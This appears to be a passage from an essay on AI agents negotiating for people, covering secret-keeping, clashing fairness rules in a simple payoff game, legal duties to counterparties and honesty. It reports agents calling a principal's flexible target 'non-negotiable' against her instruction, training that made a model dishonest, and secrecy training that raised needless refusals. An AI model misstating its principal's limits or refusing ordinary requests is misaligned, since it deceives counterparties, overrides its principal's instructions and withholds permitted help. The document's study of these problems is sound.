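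Li and Shi also trained smaller models to keep secrets, using several methods. When leaks fell, unnecessary refusals tended to rise, and no version did well on both. They consider this trade-off a structural limit, but the evidence is suggestive at best. A method they did not try might work better, and most of the attempts used models far smaller than the leading ones. Language models played all the counterparties, and people may be better at extracting secrets.

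The rule about strangers would suit someone selling a car through an advertisement, but not Mark, who wanted his coworkers to think well of him and might have been happy to tell them why he was selling. An agent needs to know which facts to keep secret and from whom, and needs a reliable way to tell its principal's messages from everyone else's. Its designers should count both leaks and needless refusals.

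### Two fair agents that cannot agree

Two loyal, honest agents can still fail to reach a deal if their principals have different ideas of fairness, just as players in the ticket game could fail to agree when they backed different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to describe this problem for AI agents.

In the simplest example, two agents choose between plans B and S without discussing it. If both choose B, the first principal gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each principal gets 2. If the agents choose differently, neither principal gets anything.

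An agent that wants the largest total chooses B, which gives 5 in total against 4 for S. An agent that wants the worse-off principal to have as much as possible chooses S, which gives that principal 2 instead of 1. If these two agents meet, both principals get nothing. This happens even if each agent's rule favours the other side, so that the agent whose principal would get 4 under B chooses S for equality and the other agent chooses B for the total. The plans also tie under the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs, since 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 are both 4. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a higher product of 4.5, but both agents have to agree to the toss.

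Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games without one, they did much worse when they followed different fairness rules. In a more complicated game, some agents mistook another agent's use of a different fairness rule for cheating and punished that agent.

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable fairness rules. When an agent notices the other side following a different fair rule, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only real cheating. Agents then failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no rule.

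Flexibility has a price, because a stubborn counterparty can exploit it. Suppose each principal can either deploy a flexible agent or tell it to insist on the plan that pays that principal more. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either plan, and we ignore the rounds they lose while searching, the average payoffs are:

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on S |
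|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. If each principal insists a third of the time, neither can gain by changing that rate, and the agents fail to agree in one negotiation out of nine. A principal therefore can't remove the problem by making its own agent more reasonable.

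These agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators seldom do, but they couldn't talk. Agents built on language models can say which rule they are using and why. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could discuss the principles for choosing an agreement before they choose one. A marketplace could also set a tie-breaking rule for everyone, such as a coin toss between the two sides' fair proposals, so that principals would have less to gain from stubborn agents. Each principal would still have to specify in her mandate which rules she can accept, and the agent should keep that list private, or the other side could pick the rule on it that is worst for her.

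### What the agent owes the counterparty

The legal duties that Liu tested mostly protect the principal, but the law also protects the other side. A human agent who defrauds someone can be liable even if the principal ordered the fraud. The principal may be liable too, and may have to honour an unauthorised deal if she led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it. A program cannot pay damages, so these risks fall on the people and companies that build and use it.

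Some professions have stricter rules. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the official comment, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not material facts. A lawyer who says that a client won't take less than $150, when the client would take $120, is usually within the rules, but she may break them if she invents a rival buyer.

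Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 3% of negotiations without a principal and 17% with one. One principal had described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues did not count this as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate tactic. But the tactic barely improved the results, and in this case the principal had told the agent not to invent a stricter limit.

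Training an agent to bargain harder can also make it less honest. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote, Anthropic says that training the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training, and the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

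An agent can be honest and still have to choose between loyalty to its principal and fairness to the other side. Suppose similar bicycles sell for $140, and a buyer's agent running on a weaker model offers $190. The seller's agent has said nothing false, but it still has to decide whether to accept.

The case for accepting is that the buyer has an agent too, and the seller's agent has no right to be generous with the seller's money. If it corrects the other side's mistakes without her permission, it is no longer acting for her. Sellers would also have reason to switch to less scrupulous agents.

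One argument against an agent accepting a buyer's mistaken offer is that the buyer may never discover the mistake. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model rated theirs. A price that depends on who has the better software has little to do with what a bicycle is worth to the buyer or seller, and many people would not accept a mistaken offer from a neighbour. Qian and colleagues also worry that repeatedly dealing with agents that take all they can get could weaken people's habits of fairness.

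Both positions are compatible with a ban on false statements, which a designer can build in regardless of what the principal wants. They differ on whether the agent may stay silent and accept the offer when a buyer offers far too much. The agent can let the seller decide by asking her beforehand what to do in that case, and whether her answer would change if the buyer were a friend. But people who think the buyer has a right to a fair price will not accept that the seller alone should decide. They would want the marketplace to set a limit that applies to every agent, for example by warning both sides when a price is far from the usual one.
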